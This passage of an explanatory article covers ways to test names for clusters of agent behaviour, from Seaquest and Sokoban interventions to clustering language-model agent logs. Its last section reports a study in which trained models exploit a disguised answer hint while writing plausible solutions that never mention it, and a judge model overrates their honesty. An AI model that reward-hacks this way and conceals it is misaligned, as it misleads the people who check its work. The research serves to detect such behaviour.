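| | Surfaces with 80% oxygen | Stays down with 80% oxygen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surfaces with 20% oxygen | 30 | 94 |
| Stays down with 20% oxygen | 8 | 68 |

The agent surfaces in 124 scenes out of 200 (62%) with little oxygen and in 38 (19%) with plenty, a difference of 43 percentage points. The two copies of a scene are not independent, so the uncertainty depends on the scenes where the agent's behaviour changed. If b scenes changed in the expected direction and c in the other, the standard error of the difference is

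√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 94, c = 8 and n = 200, the standard error is 4.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 51 points. Low oxygen clearly makes this agent more likely to surface. It also surfaced in 38 scenes with a nearly full tank, so low oxygen can't be its only reason.

The invented submarine that flees upwards from enemies and ignores its oxygen gauge might surface in 90 scenes with little oxygen and 88 with plenty. Its behaviour would change in the expected direction in 11 scenes and in the opposite direction in 9. The difference is 1 percentage point, with an interval from about −3 to 5. An analyst who had decided beforehand to require a difference of at least 10 points would reject the label.

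Repeating the test without enemies would show what the second agent is responding to. *HackAtari* (2024), a set of modified Atari games, includes one version of Seaquest with no enemies and another in which the oxygen bar stays full. The full-oxygen version allows a simpler check over whole games: an agent that surfaces only for air should stop surfacing, while one that surfaces to flee enemies should continue. HackAtari overwrites the console's memory during play, and the same technique could set the oxygen to a chosen level.

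The edited oxygen level has to appear in every frame the agent sees, or the bar will seem to jump, which could spoil the result. The submarine also needs enough air to last four seconds, or it may run out before the agent can respond. As a control, one can overwrite the oxygen level with its existing value, which should change nothing.

Atrey and colleagues warn against *fat-hand* interventions, which are meant to change one thing but also change others that matter. Comparing a moment before refuelling with one after it would be a poor test because the submarine's position and the enemies would differ as well as the oxygen. Even a careful edit to the oxygen level may change two cues at once. Zahavy and colleagues found groups of low-oxygen states in which the bar flickers, so an agent might respond to the flicker rather than the bar's length. Testing ten oxygen levels instead of two would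 help distinguish these explanations. A sudden rise in surfacing at the level where the flicker starts would suggest that the agent responds to the flicker, while a gradual rise would suggest that it responds to the length.

The deep Q-network's response to low oxygen depended on having a diver aboard, so it is worth repeating the comparison in scenes without one to see whether the effect of oxygen disappears.

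### Prediction by people and by language models

A good label should also help people predict what an agent will do in situations they haven't seen. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing people into three groups, giving the first the label "surfaces when short of air", the second "surfaces to escape enemies", and the third no label. All three groups would see the same new scenes and predict whether the submarine will surface in each, and the researchers would score their predictions against what the agent does.

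The test needs scenes where the two labels imply different actions, such as an almost empty tank with no enemies nearby. Suppose the labels differ in this way in only one in 20 moments of ordinary play, and the agent always acts as the correct label implies. Someone who applies the wrong label perfectly will still predict correctly 95% of the time, so a test on ordinary play would barely separate the groups.

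The group without a label shows how well people do on their own assumptions. Most would probably expect a submarine to surface for air. If that is why the agent surfaces, this group may score as well as the group with the correct label, which would mean that the label is true but adds little to what people already assume. If the agent is really fleeing, this group may score worse than chance. The group with the wrong label shows whether people use labels at all. If it scores as well as the group with the correct label, either people are ignoring the labels or both labels lead to the same predictions in those scenes.

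Two recent studies use parts of this design. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, then tested whether they could find the causes of an agent's failures. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave people an explanation of why a team of agents had failed at a task on one map, then asked them to predict behaviour on a second map. People given this explanation answered more questions correctly than people given a simpler one. Neither study included a group given a wrong explanation, so part of any benefit could come from reading something that directs attention to the relevant objects.

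The wording of the question matters too. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked participants whether an explanation was reasonable and helpful, and what the agent would do next "according to the explanation". Someone who understands a false explanation can still answer that last question correctly. In *Interactive Explanations*, by contrast, the right answer was known, as it was for the StarCraft II expert whose rules the researchers had written. Participants had to find the event that made the car change its policy, and in one task they tried to refute their own hypotheses. Asking people to look for counterexamples is also a good idea when testing cluster names, because someone who looks only for segments that fit will usually find some.

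In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of people to evaluate explanations. They trained three agents in Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making: one rewarded for progress towards diamonds, one for hoarding items, and one penalised for attacking monsters. Other language models explained the agents' behaviour in answer to 41 questions. The evaluating model read each explanation and wrote five predictions, each pairing a change to the game state with the action the agent should take afterwards. A program made each change, ran the agent and checked whether it took the predicted action.

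| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 20% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 14% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 17–18% | 0.89–0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 18% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims | 46% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A language model also scored the explanations from 0 to 1 for informativeness and fluency. The explanations were fluent and seemed informative even when most of the predictions drawn from them were wrong. It helped to split the draft into separate claims, test the doubtful ones by changing the game state, and remove those that failed. Asking the model to reconsider its draft did not help.

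The improvement to 46% may be partly because the method resembles the test, since both involve editing the same scene and watching the agent. Different explanations are also tested with different questions, and Kim and colleagues note that a few simple claims can lead to easier predictions. But their choice of agents was sensible, because someone who knows Crafter but not these agents would have trouble guessing that one of them avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is therefore less likely to be mistaken for knowledge of the agent.

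A name can predict behaviour accurately and still give the wrong reason for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a verbal description of a network's internal state can contain everything needed to reconstruct that state "while saying something false about it". The same can happen with behaviour. The name "surfaces about every 40 seconds" might predict the trips of an agent that is actually reading its gauge. A prediction test can rule out an alternative explanation only if it includes scenes where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

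### Are altered states a fair test?

A neural network may respond strangely to input unlike anything in its training, so if an edited scene is too unfamiliar, the agent's response may be a poor guide to its reasons in ordinary play. This is a serious objection to edits made directly on the screen, such as blurring a patch or erasing half of the oxygen bar, because the game might never produce such an image.

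Atrey and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the game's state and then having the game render the screen. The resulting image is one the game can produce, but the agent may never have encountered it. In Seaquest, an analyst can reduce that risk by keeping only edited scenes that closely resemble moments in the recordings. Many should pass, because submarines spend time in deep water with both full and nearly empty oxygen tanks.

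In CoinRun, you can't tell from the training levels whether the agent is going for the coin or for the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end. Any level that puts the coin elsewhere is new to the agent. Either name may be good enough for someone who only wants to summarise play in the training levels. But anyone who uses "going for the coin" to predict what happens when the coin is somewhere else is making a claim about unfamiliar levels, so it is fair to test the name on them.

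It also helps to predict what the agent will do instead, not just that it will do badly. An agent confused by a misplaced coin might wander or fall into lava. Langosco and colleagues' agents got past the obstacles and ran to the right, as expected under the rival name. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and the rival one, in levels where the two conflict. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the rival is much better evidence of a wrong name than a low score alone. In the oxygen test, the submarine should still shoot and dodge normally after the edit. If it starts drifting aimlessly, a change in surfacing is only weak evidence about the name.

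A fall in score on an altered game might only mean that the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues answered this objection differently, by making games easier. In one version of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, all the cars stand still. People who had practised the original versions of 15 games scored better on 13 of the altered ones, but the agents' scores mostly collapsed. Even IMPALA, the most robust type of screen-based agent, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

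These results are strong evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do. They are weaker evidence about any particular label, because a scene that is easy for a person can still be unfamiliar to a network. An agent that fails to cross among stationary cars may have relied on the cars' movement to time its steps, or the motionless screen may have disrupted it in some other way. The Pong test is more specific because it removes the one cue Blüml and colleagues suspected and leaves the ball in view. They made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball was coming towards the agent.

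Training the agent on altered scenes would make the scenes familiar to it, but would also change the agent. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents much more likely to seek it. Testing those agents would reveal little about why the original agent ran to the right.

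## How can a label be tested inside the network?

A label for a cluster of activations is a claim about what the agent's network computes between the screen and the action. One can test this claim by changing the activations while the agent plays, without changing the game, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the label implies. Changing the oxygen level in the game can show that the agent responds to oxygen, but not what the network computes in between.

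### Readable is not the same as used

The logistic regressions in the Capture the Flag study are *probes*, simple models that read information from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a network might not use the information a probe can read, because activations can include information left over from earlier processing. For example, a probe could read the oxygen level perfectly from a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, but erasing that unit would not change any of the agent's actions.

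Probes can detect a concept inside a network even when the network's behaviour suggests the concept is missing. Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, so researchers can change the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on positions where it blunders at the lowest rating but chooses the best move at higher ones. Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Someone who clustered the low-rated play might name a group "overlooking the threat", although the network had apparently represented the threat and failed to act on it.

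*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) shows that in Leela, another chess network, editing the activations on the squares of certain future moves has an unusually large effect on the move the network chooses now. Probes can also read the opponent's replies from the activations, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found no conclusive evidence from such edits that the replies affect the network's choice.

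A network can also use information that a probe recovers poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a network that counts objects in images. Replacing some middle-layer activations changed the network's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer.

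### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a direction v in activation space, scaled to length 1, stands for the label "filling oxygen". A simple way to get v is to subtract the average activations in another cluster, such as "fighting at the surface", from the average in the "filling oxygen" cluster. The dot product v·h then measures how far the activations h lie along v.

*Ablation* removes the information. The analyst records m, the average of v·h in ordinary play, starts the agent from moments shortly before it refuels, and at every step replaces h with

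h − (v·h − m)v.

The edit holds the coordinate along v at its average and leaves all directions at right angles to v unchanged. If the label is faithful, the agent should refuel less often when its oxygen is low but still dodge and shoot normally. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction contains on average only 1/512 of the squared length of h, so erasing one as a control will usually change very little. A fair control instead subtracts a random vector of the same length as the change that the real edit made.

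*Steering* adds the direction instead, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the label is faithful, the agent should refuel more often as α increases, at least until the edit is so large that it disrupts the agent's behaviour generally. The basic control adds a random vector of length α. A second control adds the direction for a different label, to test whether the effect is specific to v or occurs with any direction the network uses.

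*Activation patching* swaps activations between two runs. The analyst saves the activations from a moment in one cluster, the donor, and inserts them while the agent plays on from a moment in another cluster, the receiver. In the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network, swapping all the activations would be useless as a test, because the network calculates its action values from that layer alone. The receiver would have to choose the donor's action whatever the label meant. A more informative swap changes only the coordinate along v, replacing the receiver's activations h with

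h + (v·d − v·h)v,

where d is the donor's activations. The receiver should then start to behave like the donor's cluster. One control makes a random change of the same size, and another uses a donor from the receiver's own cluster, which should change little.

### A swap with invented numbers

The test could start from 200 moments when a submarine with a diver aboard is fighting at the surface and 200 when it is filling its oxygen, each from a different game. The agent plays on for 60 steps from each moment, and the edit is repeated at every step because an agent without memory computes new activations from each screen. A fighting submarine has switched if it stops shooting and waits for its tank to fill, and a refuelling one if it leaves and starts shooting before the tank is full. The results might look like this.

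| Edit | Fighting submarines that switch to refuelling | Refuelling submarines that switch to fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 (8%) | 20 (10%) |
| Donor from the same cluster | 18 (9%) | 22 (11%) |
| Random change of equal size | 22 (11%) | 28 (14%) |
| Donor from the other cluster | 106 (53%) | 34 (17%) |

Among the fighting submarines, the swap caused 42 percentage points more switches than the random change. If 92 scenes switched only after the real swap and 8 only after the random one, the formula from the oxygen test gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 50 points. The direction clearly helps to start refuelling. In the other column, the swap caused only 3 points more switches than the random change, which could easily be chance. The agent may have a second way to keep refuelling once it has begun, so that it doesn't need the direction to continue.

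Even the 53% would not show that the word "oxygen" is right. If the sea is usually emptier when the agent refuels, v will contain information about enemies as well as the tank, and the swap may have worked by making the sea appear empty. The average difference in activations between the paired scenes from the oxygen test would give a direction for oxygen itself. Writing the low-oxygen value into a scene with a full tank should make the agent surface if it surfaces because its oxygen is low, but should have no effect if it surfaces to escape enemies.

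### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have run such tests on concepts they defined by hand. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent with no built-in model of the game Sokoban plans its moves. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers with memory, and each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

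Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They trained probes on recordings of 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Across the whole grid, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

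To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the 32 activations at each square of the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level using the long route. The table gives the average success rates for five trained probes and five random vectors of similar length.

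| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes outperformed the random vectors in every case, but the random vectors often succeeded too. Their success rate also varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, it averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five vectors must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. An experiment with a single random direction could therefore have given a misleadingly high or low baseline. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. The box edits in layer 3 are the clearest result because the random vectors rarely worked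 there.

The edits worked best at intermediate strengths. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strength and hurt at high strength, probably because the activations moved too far from anything the network normally produces. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success, especially for the agent's own path. The label "planning the long path" would be slightly misleading for these edits, because much of their effect came from steering the network away from the short path.

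Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and ruins the puzzle. The agent solved none of them unless it had extra time before moving. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time. A random disturbance might make an agent take a detour, but it is less likely to make it solve a puzzle. In layer 2, the edit to the agent's direction was highly successful, but the edit to the box's direction did no better than random vectors. A null result in one layer is therefore poor evidence that an agent doesn't use a concept.

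*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later paper on Sokoban, reads the plans directly from individual channels of such a network, without training a probe. This reduces the concern that the probe, rather than the network, computed the plan.

### The maze agent and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the upper right of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So neither "seeking cheese" nor "seeking the corner" would be a faithful label for all of the agent's behaviour.

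A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred action where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information that affects its choice.

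An appendix adds a control with 11 randomly chosen channels and this time averages the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-following channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed. But about 70% of their effect remained when the position stayed the same, and Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Part of the gap between this and the 40% arises because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way to go.

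They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at the grid position where they wanted it to go. To measure success, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a step, an agent would have less than a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, though it could still arrive after a detour. The edits worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

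Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector made in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to represent something like "there is cheese here" and not "go and get cheese". Testing only subtraction in a single maze would not have distinguished between these labels.

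### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit or channel often responds to several unrelated things, and one quantity can be spread over several units, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for robots. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate these quantities. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features.

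Jiao and colleagues steered Maia-2's internal features to test whether it could make better use of information it already represented. Strengthening the features associated with a relevant concept raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random steering raised it to only 16.3%. The probes' accuracy hardly changed. Retraining the network's final layer raised the share to 82.8%, but that layer was trained on examples of the best moves and could have learned new behaviour from them. They note that recovering good moves this way doesn't identify the mechanism that normally makes Maia-2 play worse.

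Names for features, like names for clusters, can rest on observation alone. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and must work out which applies from whether its moves are accepted. One feature was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the rules. Tan and colleagues interpret this as trying out a rule. They also measured how well features matched simpler concepts, such as the chosen bucket. Selected features were active for every choice of the relevant bucket, but only 51% of the decisions on which they were active involved that bucket. The autoencoder had also learned partly by predicting the agent's action scores, so we should expect its features to match actions. Switching off the "trying out a rule" feature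 would show whether it affects the agent's first move.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that removing a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour can have a smaller effect than removing one less strongly associated with it. Random features are an important control here too. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switched off features in robot policies throughout attempts at a task and compared the effects with those of switching off randomly chosen active features. It interprets one set of results as showing that the policy was sensitive to edits in general, not to features linked to particular events.

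### When an edit works by another route

An edit can produce the predicted behaviour through a part of the network that ordinarily does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three units. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the first unit has no effect on it. An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3.

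Swapping the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second case into the first changes the activations to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3, as if the swap had transferred the input. But the network never normally uses its second unit. The difference between the cases came from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and the swap carried it into the second unit. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output exposes this. Only the second unit is left, and it is 0 in both cases, so the swap does nothing. In the last layer of a deep Q-network, the part to remove is easy to calculate because the weights W map it to zero.

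This also happens in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in one language model, an edit along such a direction reduced the preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer changed it by only 8%. The paper also cites a reply that such effects can still be meaningful. An unusually large edit is another warning sign. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that effective steering vectors in two language models were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change they were supposed to imitate.

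A label may be right even if an edit fails, because a second part of the network may do the same job, a problem that also arises when removing one cluster at a time from the training data. Testing the label would then require editing both parts together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found that, in language models, joint edits revealed a predicted interaction more than ten times as strongly as single edits in 171 of 185 runs.

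### From a direction to a trajectory label

Trajectory clusters have a further problem, because most of a segment comes after the decision the label is supposed to explain. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) demonstrated this in a small grid world with an upper and a lower route to the goal. They labelled recordings by route, subtracted the average activations for one route from those for the other, and added the difference to the agent's activations as it played. Unedited, the agent took the upper route 43% of the time. Steering it towards the upper route gave 41%, and adding a random vector gave 45%.

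The agent has no memory, so its activations at the fork are identical whichever way it is about to go. The averages differ only because the agent sees different squares afterwards. The "filling oxygen" label could have the same problem. Most of its segments show a submarine already at the surface, so the average activations may mainly encode being there. Adding them in deep water might discourage the agent from going up, if the network responds as though the submarine were already there.

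Poupart and colleagues avoided this problem by using the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the activations, which gives the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. They calculated this gradient for each recorded decision, weighted it by how well the rest of the run matched the desired route, and averaged the results. Adding the resulting vector raised the use of the upper route to 82%. In a football game, the same method raised a team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 a match, while a random vector left them at 5.6. But because the researchers chose the behaviour first and then searched for a vector that produces it, these results show that the behaviour can be induced, not why the agent normally does it. Poupart and colleagues make the same point about interpreting their vectors.

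No published study appears to have applied any of these tests to a named trajectory cluster. Bush and colleagues and Mini and colleagues tested concepts they had defined themselves, and Poupart and colleagues labelled the routes by hand. The Capture the Flag study compared its named behaviours with activations, but only by observing both.

"Filling oxygen" would be a good label to test first, because the behaviour it implies depends on the situation. Shih and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model that kept track of a changing state. They altered the stored state and then varied the next instruction, and the model applied each instruction to the altered state. That result is much harder to produce by pushing a network towards one answer. In Seaquest, a researcher could write a low-oxygen value into the activations of a deep Q-network like the one Zahavy and colleagues studied,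 while the submarine is in deep water with a full tank. The submarine should then surface completely if it has a diver aboard, and otherwise rise to just below the surface and keep shooting. If it surfaced completely in both cases, the edited direction would more likely represent going up than low oxygen.

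## Does the method work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step the model writes text, which may include its reasoning, and can request a *tool call*, such as running a command or opening a web page. A program called the *harness* carries out the call and returns the result at the next step. The trajectory is therefore mostly text, which other language models can summarise and name, so nobody has to choose game features or watch replays. But unlike a Seaquest recording, the text often includes the agent's own explanation of what it is doing, and that explanation can end up as the cluster's name.

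### From conversations to named clusters

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind. It clusters conversations by the user's goal, not the model's approach, but the same steps could sort an agent's runs by strategy.

1. **Summarise.** A language model writes a short summary of the user's goal in each conversation.
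2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each summary into 1,536 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** K-means sorts the embeddings into more clusters than the analyst expects to need.
4. **Name.** A language model reads ten random summaries from inside a cluster and ten from outside it, then describes the cluster.
5. **Merge.** The program embeds the descriptions and finds the two most similar clusters. The language model sees ten summaries from each, plus ten from other clusters, and decides whether to merge them. A merged cluster gets a new description.

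The similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). Merging stops when the model has refused to merge as many pairs in a row as there are clusters. Fifty clusters form 1,225 pairs, but 50 refusals in a row would end the process, so the model mostly considers pairs whose descriptions are already similar.

Soroka and colleagues found that the outside examples in step 4 improve the descriptions. Without them, a model describing clusters of shopping conversations could call every cluster "online shopping". Random outside examples are still easy to distinguish from the cluster, and drawing them from the nearest cluster would force the model to name a finer difference. Ten examples can also miss a topic. If one in ten conversations in a cluster is about refunds, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten examples mentions them.

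The clusters were very similar across repeated runs for general chats, shopping, and a mixed set of technical tasks, but unstable for insurance underwriting and programming help. Soroka and colleagues suggest that the last two sets can be divided in more than one sensible way, for example by programming language or by type of question. They also had GPT-4.1 label the conversations one at a time, reusing an earlier label or inventing a new one. Those labels changed with the order of the conversations, and GPT-4.1 put all the shopping conversations in one cluster.

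According to Soroka and colleagues, a language model makes a clustering decision only in the merging step. But the summaries also affect the clusters, because k-means can separate conversations only by what the summaries contain. A summary of the user's goal will usually leave out the agent's mistakes. An analyst who wants to cluster strategies has to change the summarising prompt, and should check whether rewording the new prompt changes the clusters.

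### Clustering single steps

A long run mixes many activities, so a single summary leaves out most of them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds and clusters every message, tool call and tool result separately. In its simplest version, k-means forms the clusters and a language model names each one from a small sample of steps. The system can process millions of steps with little compute because the language model reads only the samples. Each run also becomes a path from cluster to cluster, much like those Zahavy and colleagues studied in Atari games.

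Dar warns that long blocks of code can influence an embedding even when they are irrelevant to the behaviour, and that old clusters may fit new behaviour poorly. In the simple version, a new step always joins the nearest cluster, so an unfamiliar kind of mistake will get an existing name. Tool results also count as steps, so a cluster named "permission error" mainly describes the computer's response, and the agents in it may have had little else in common.

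In a more elaborate version, a coding agent inspects the clusters, then splits or merges them. It can also define a cluster as every step that matches a text pattern, such as "permission denied". A pattern will miss errors worded differently, but anyone can check which steps belong to the cluster.

### A shared list of behaviours

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote a codebook (a list of categories with definitions) instead of letting a model invent names. It has 10 actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers.

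To check that people could apply the categories consistently, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of labels that agree and e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. Between a language model and one of the researchers, it was 0.74 and 0.71. These are good scores, but the sentences came from research papers, whose writers had already described the behaviour in words like "plan" and "verify". Raw logs are much messier.

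In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same ten actions to label raw logs. They collected 345,667 trajectories from public benchmarks and kept 27,803, from 80 models. A limit of 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness excluded nearly half of the trajectories. Most of the other exclusions were too short or incomplete, or came from models outside the study.

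Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to copy up to three short quotes from each of the 947,383 steps and label each quote with a category. They turned these labels into 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and added 107 measures of word use. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

They then used *factor analysis*, which looks for features that rise and fall together across models. Because it groups features rather than trajectories, it describes a model's general style and can't explain a particular decision. They named the six resulting factors planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The first two come from the action labels and the other four from word use.

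"Planful" and "deliberate" are very stable, as both reappeared each time Zhao and colleagues removed one of the 12 task types and repeated the analysis. The step labels they are based on are much less reliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the model's labels (kappa) was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The published counts imply that the person found planning in only 7 of the 22 steps where the model had, and reasoning in only 4 of 18.

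Fifty-six steps are too few for a precise estimate. Random labelling mistakes would largely average out over hundreds of thousands of steps, but systematic ones would not. If the labelling model treated every "Let me look at the file" as planning, a "planful" agent would be one that often writes "Let me", and the factor would be just as stable.

The method also can't count plans that don't appear in an agent's log. GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-Mini score lowest on "planful", but OpenAI does not release their full reasoning, so they may plan without leaving a record. Missing reasoning can't explain every low score, because GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning is open, scores almost as low as o4-Mini.

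"Responsible" is a misleading name for this factor. Models score high on it if they use words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", which is closer to politeness, but most people would take "responsible" to mean that an agent is careful with their files. Zhao and colleagues matched the factor to the models' self-reported agreeableness on a personality questionnaire, and found a correlation of −0.20. For "energetic" and extraversion, the correlation was 0.07. They conclude that the personality a model reports is largely unrelated to its behaviour. That may be true, but we would also expect weak correlations if the factors had the wrong names. Checking whether "responsible" scores correlate with something an agent does, such as asking before it deletes a file, would help to distinguish these explanations.

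### When the "honest" cluster isn't honest

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare chance to check a language model's names against an experiment. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. Wang and colleagues trained language models on maths and programming problems whose prompts contained a disguised hint. In the maths problems, the correct answer appeared as the problem's ID number. In one example, a model wrote a plausible solution that reached the correct answer, 6, and never mentioned the hint. Without the hint, it answered 5.

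For each response, they calculated a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. They compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers and used k-means to form two clusters. For each cluster, GPT-5.3 then labelled the 16 responses closest to the centre as hacking, not hacking or unclear. They treated the cluster with the larger share of "not hacking" labels as the honest one.

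The check was to replace the correct hint with a wrong one and run the model again. The original response counted as honest if the answer was still correct, and as hacking if the answer was correct only with the correct hint. The table gives averages over four clustering runs.

| Problems and training step | Honest cluster: GPT-5.3 | Honest cluster: hint test | Other cluster: GPT-5.3 | Other cluster: hint test |
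| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, steps 75–375 | 94–100% honest | 55–59% honest | 0–16% honest | about 9% honest |
| Maths, step 5 | 84% | 80% | 44% | 36% |
| Maths, step 10 | 75% | 82% | 39% | 34% |
| Maths, step 15 | 77% | 75% | 33% | 23% |
| Maths, step 20 | 55% | 47% | 31% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.3 always gave the name "honest" to the cluster that was more honest according to the hint test. But in programming, more than 40% of the responses in that cluster failed the test, although GPT-5.3 had approved nearly all of those it read. In maths, its estimates for the honest cluster were much more accurate, and at step 10 it underestimated the cluster's honesty. By step 20, the name "honest" would have been wrong for most of the cluster's responses, which were hacks. The cluster was still far more honest than average, since about 92% of all responses were hacks by then.

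Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.3 tends to overestimate honesty. The size of the overestimate is uncertain because the two columns probably cover different responses. With 16 responses, changing one label moves the share by 6.25 points, but some hint-test results vary by less than one point between runs, so they must come from many more responses, probably the whole cluster. The 16 responses closest to the centre may really have been more honest than the rest. Applying the hint test to those 16 would measure GPT-5.3's mistakes directly.

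The hint test may also be too strict. A model that solved the problem properly the first time could still be misled by a wrong hint, or fail on the second attempt by chance. Running the model again with the hint unchanged would show how often it fails by chance alone.

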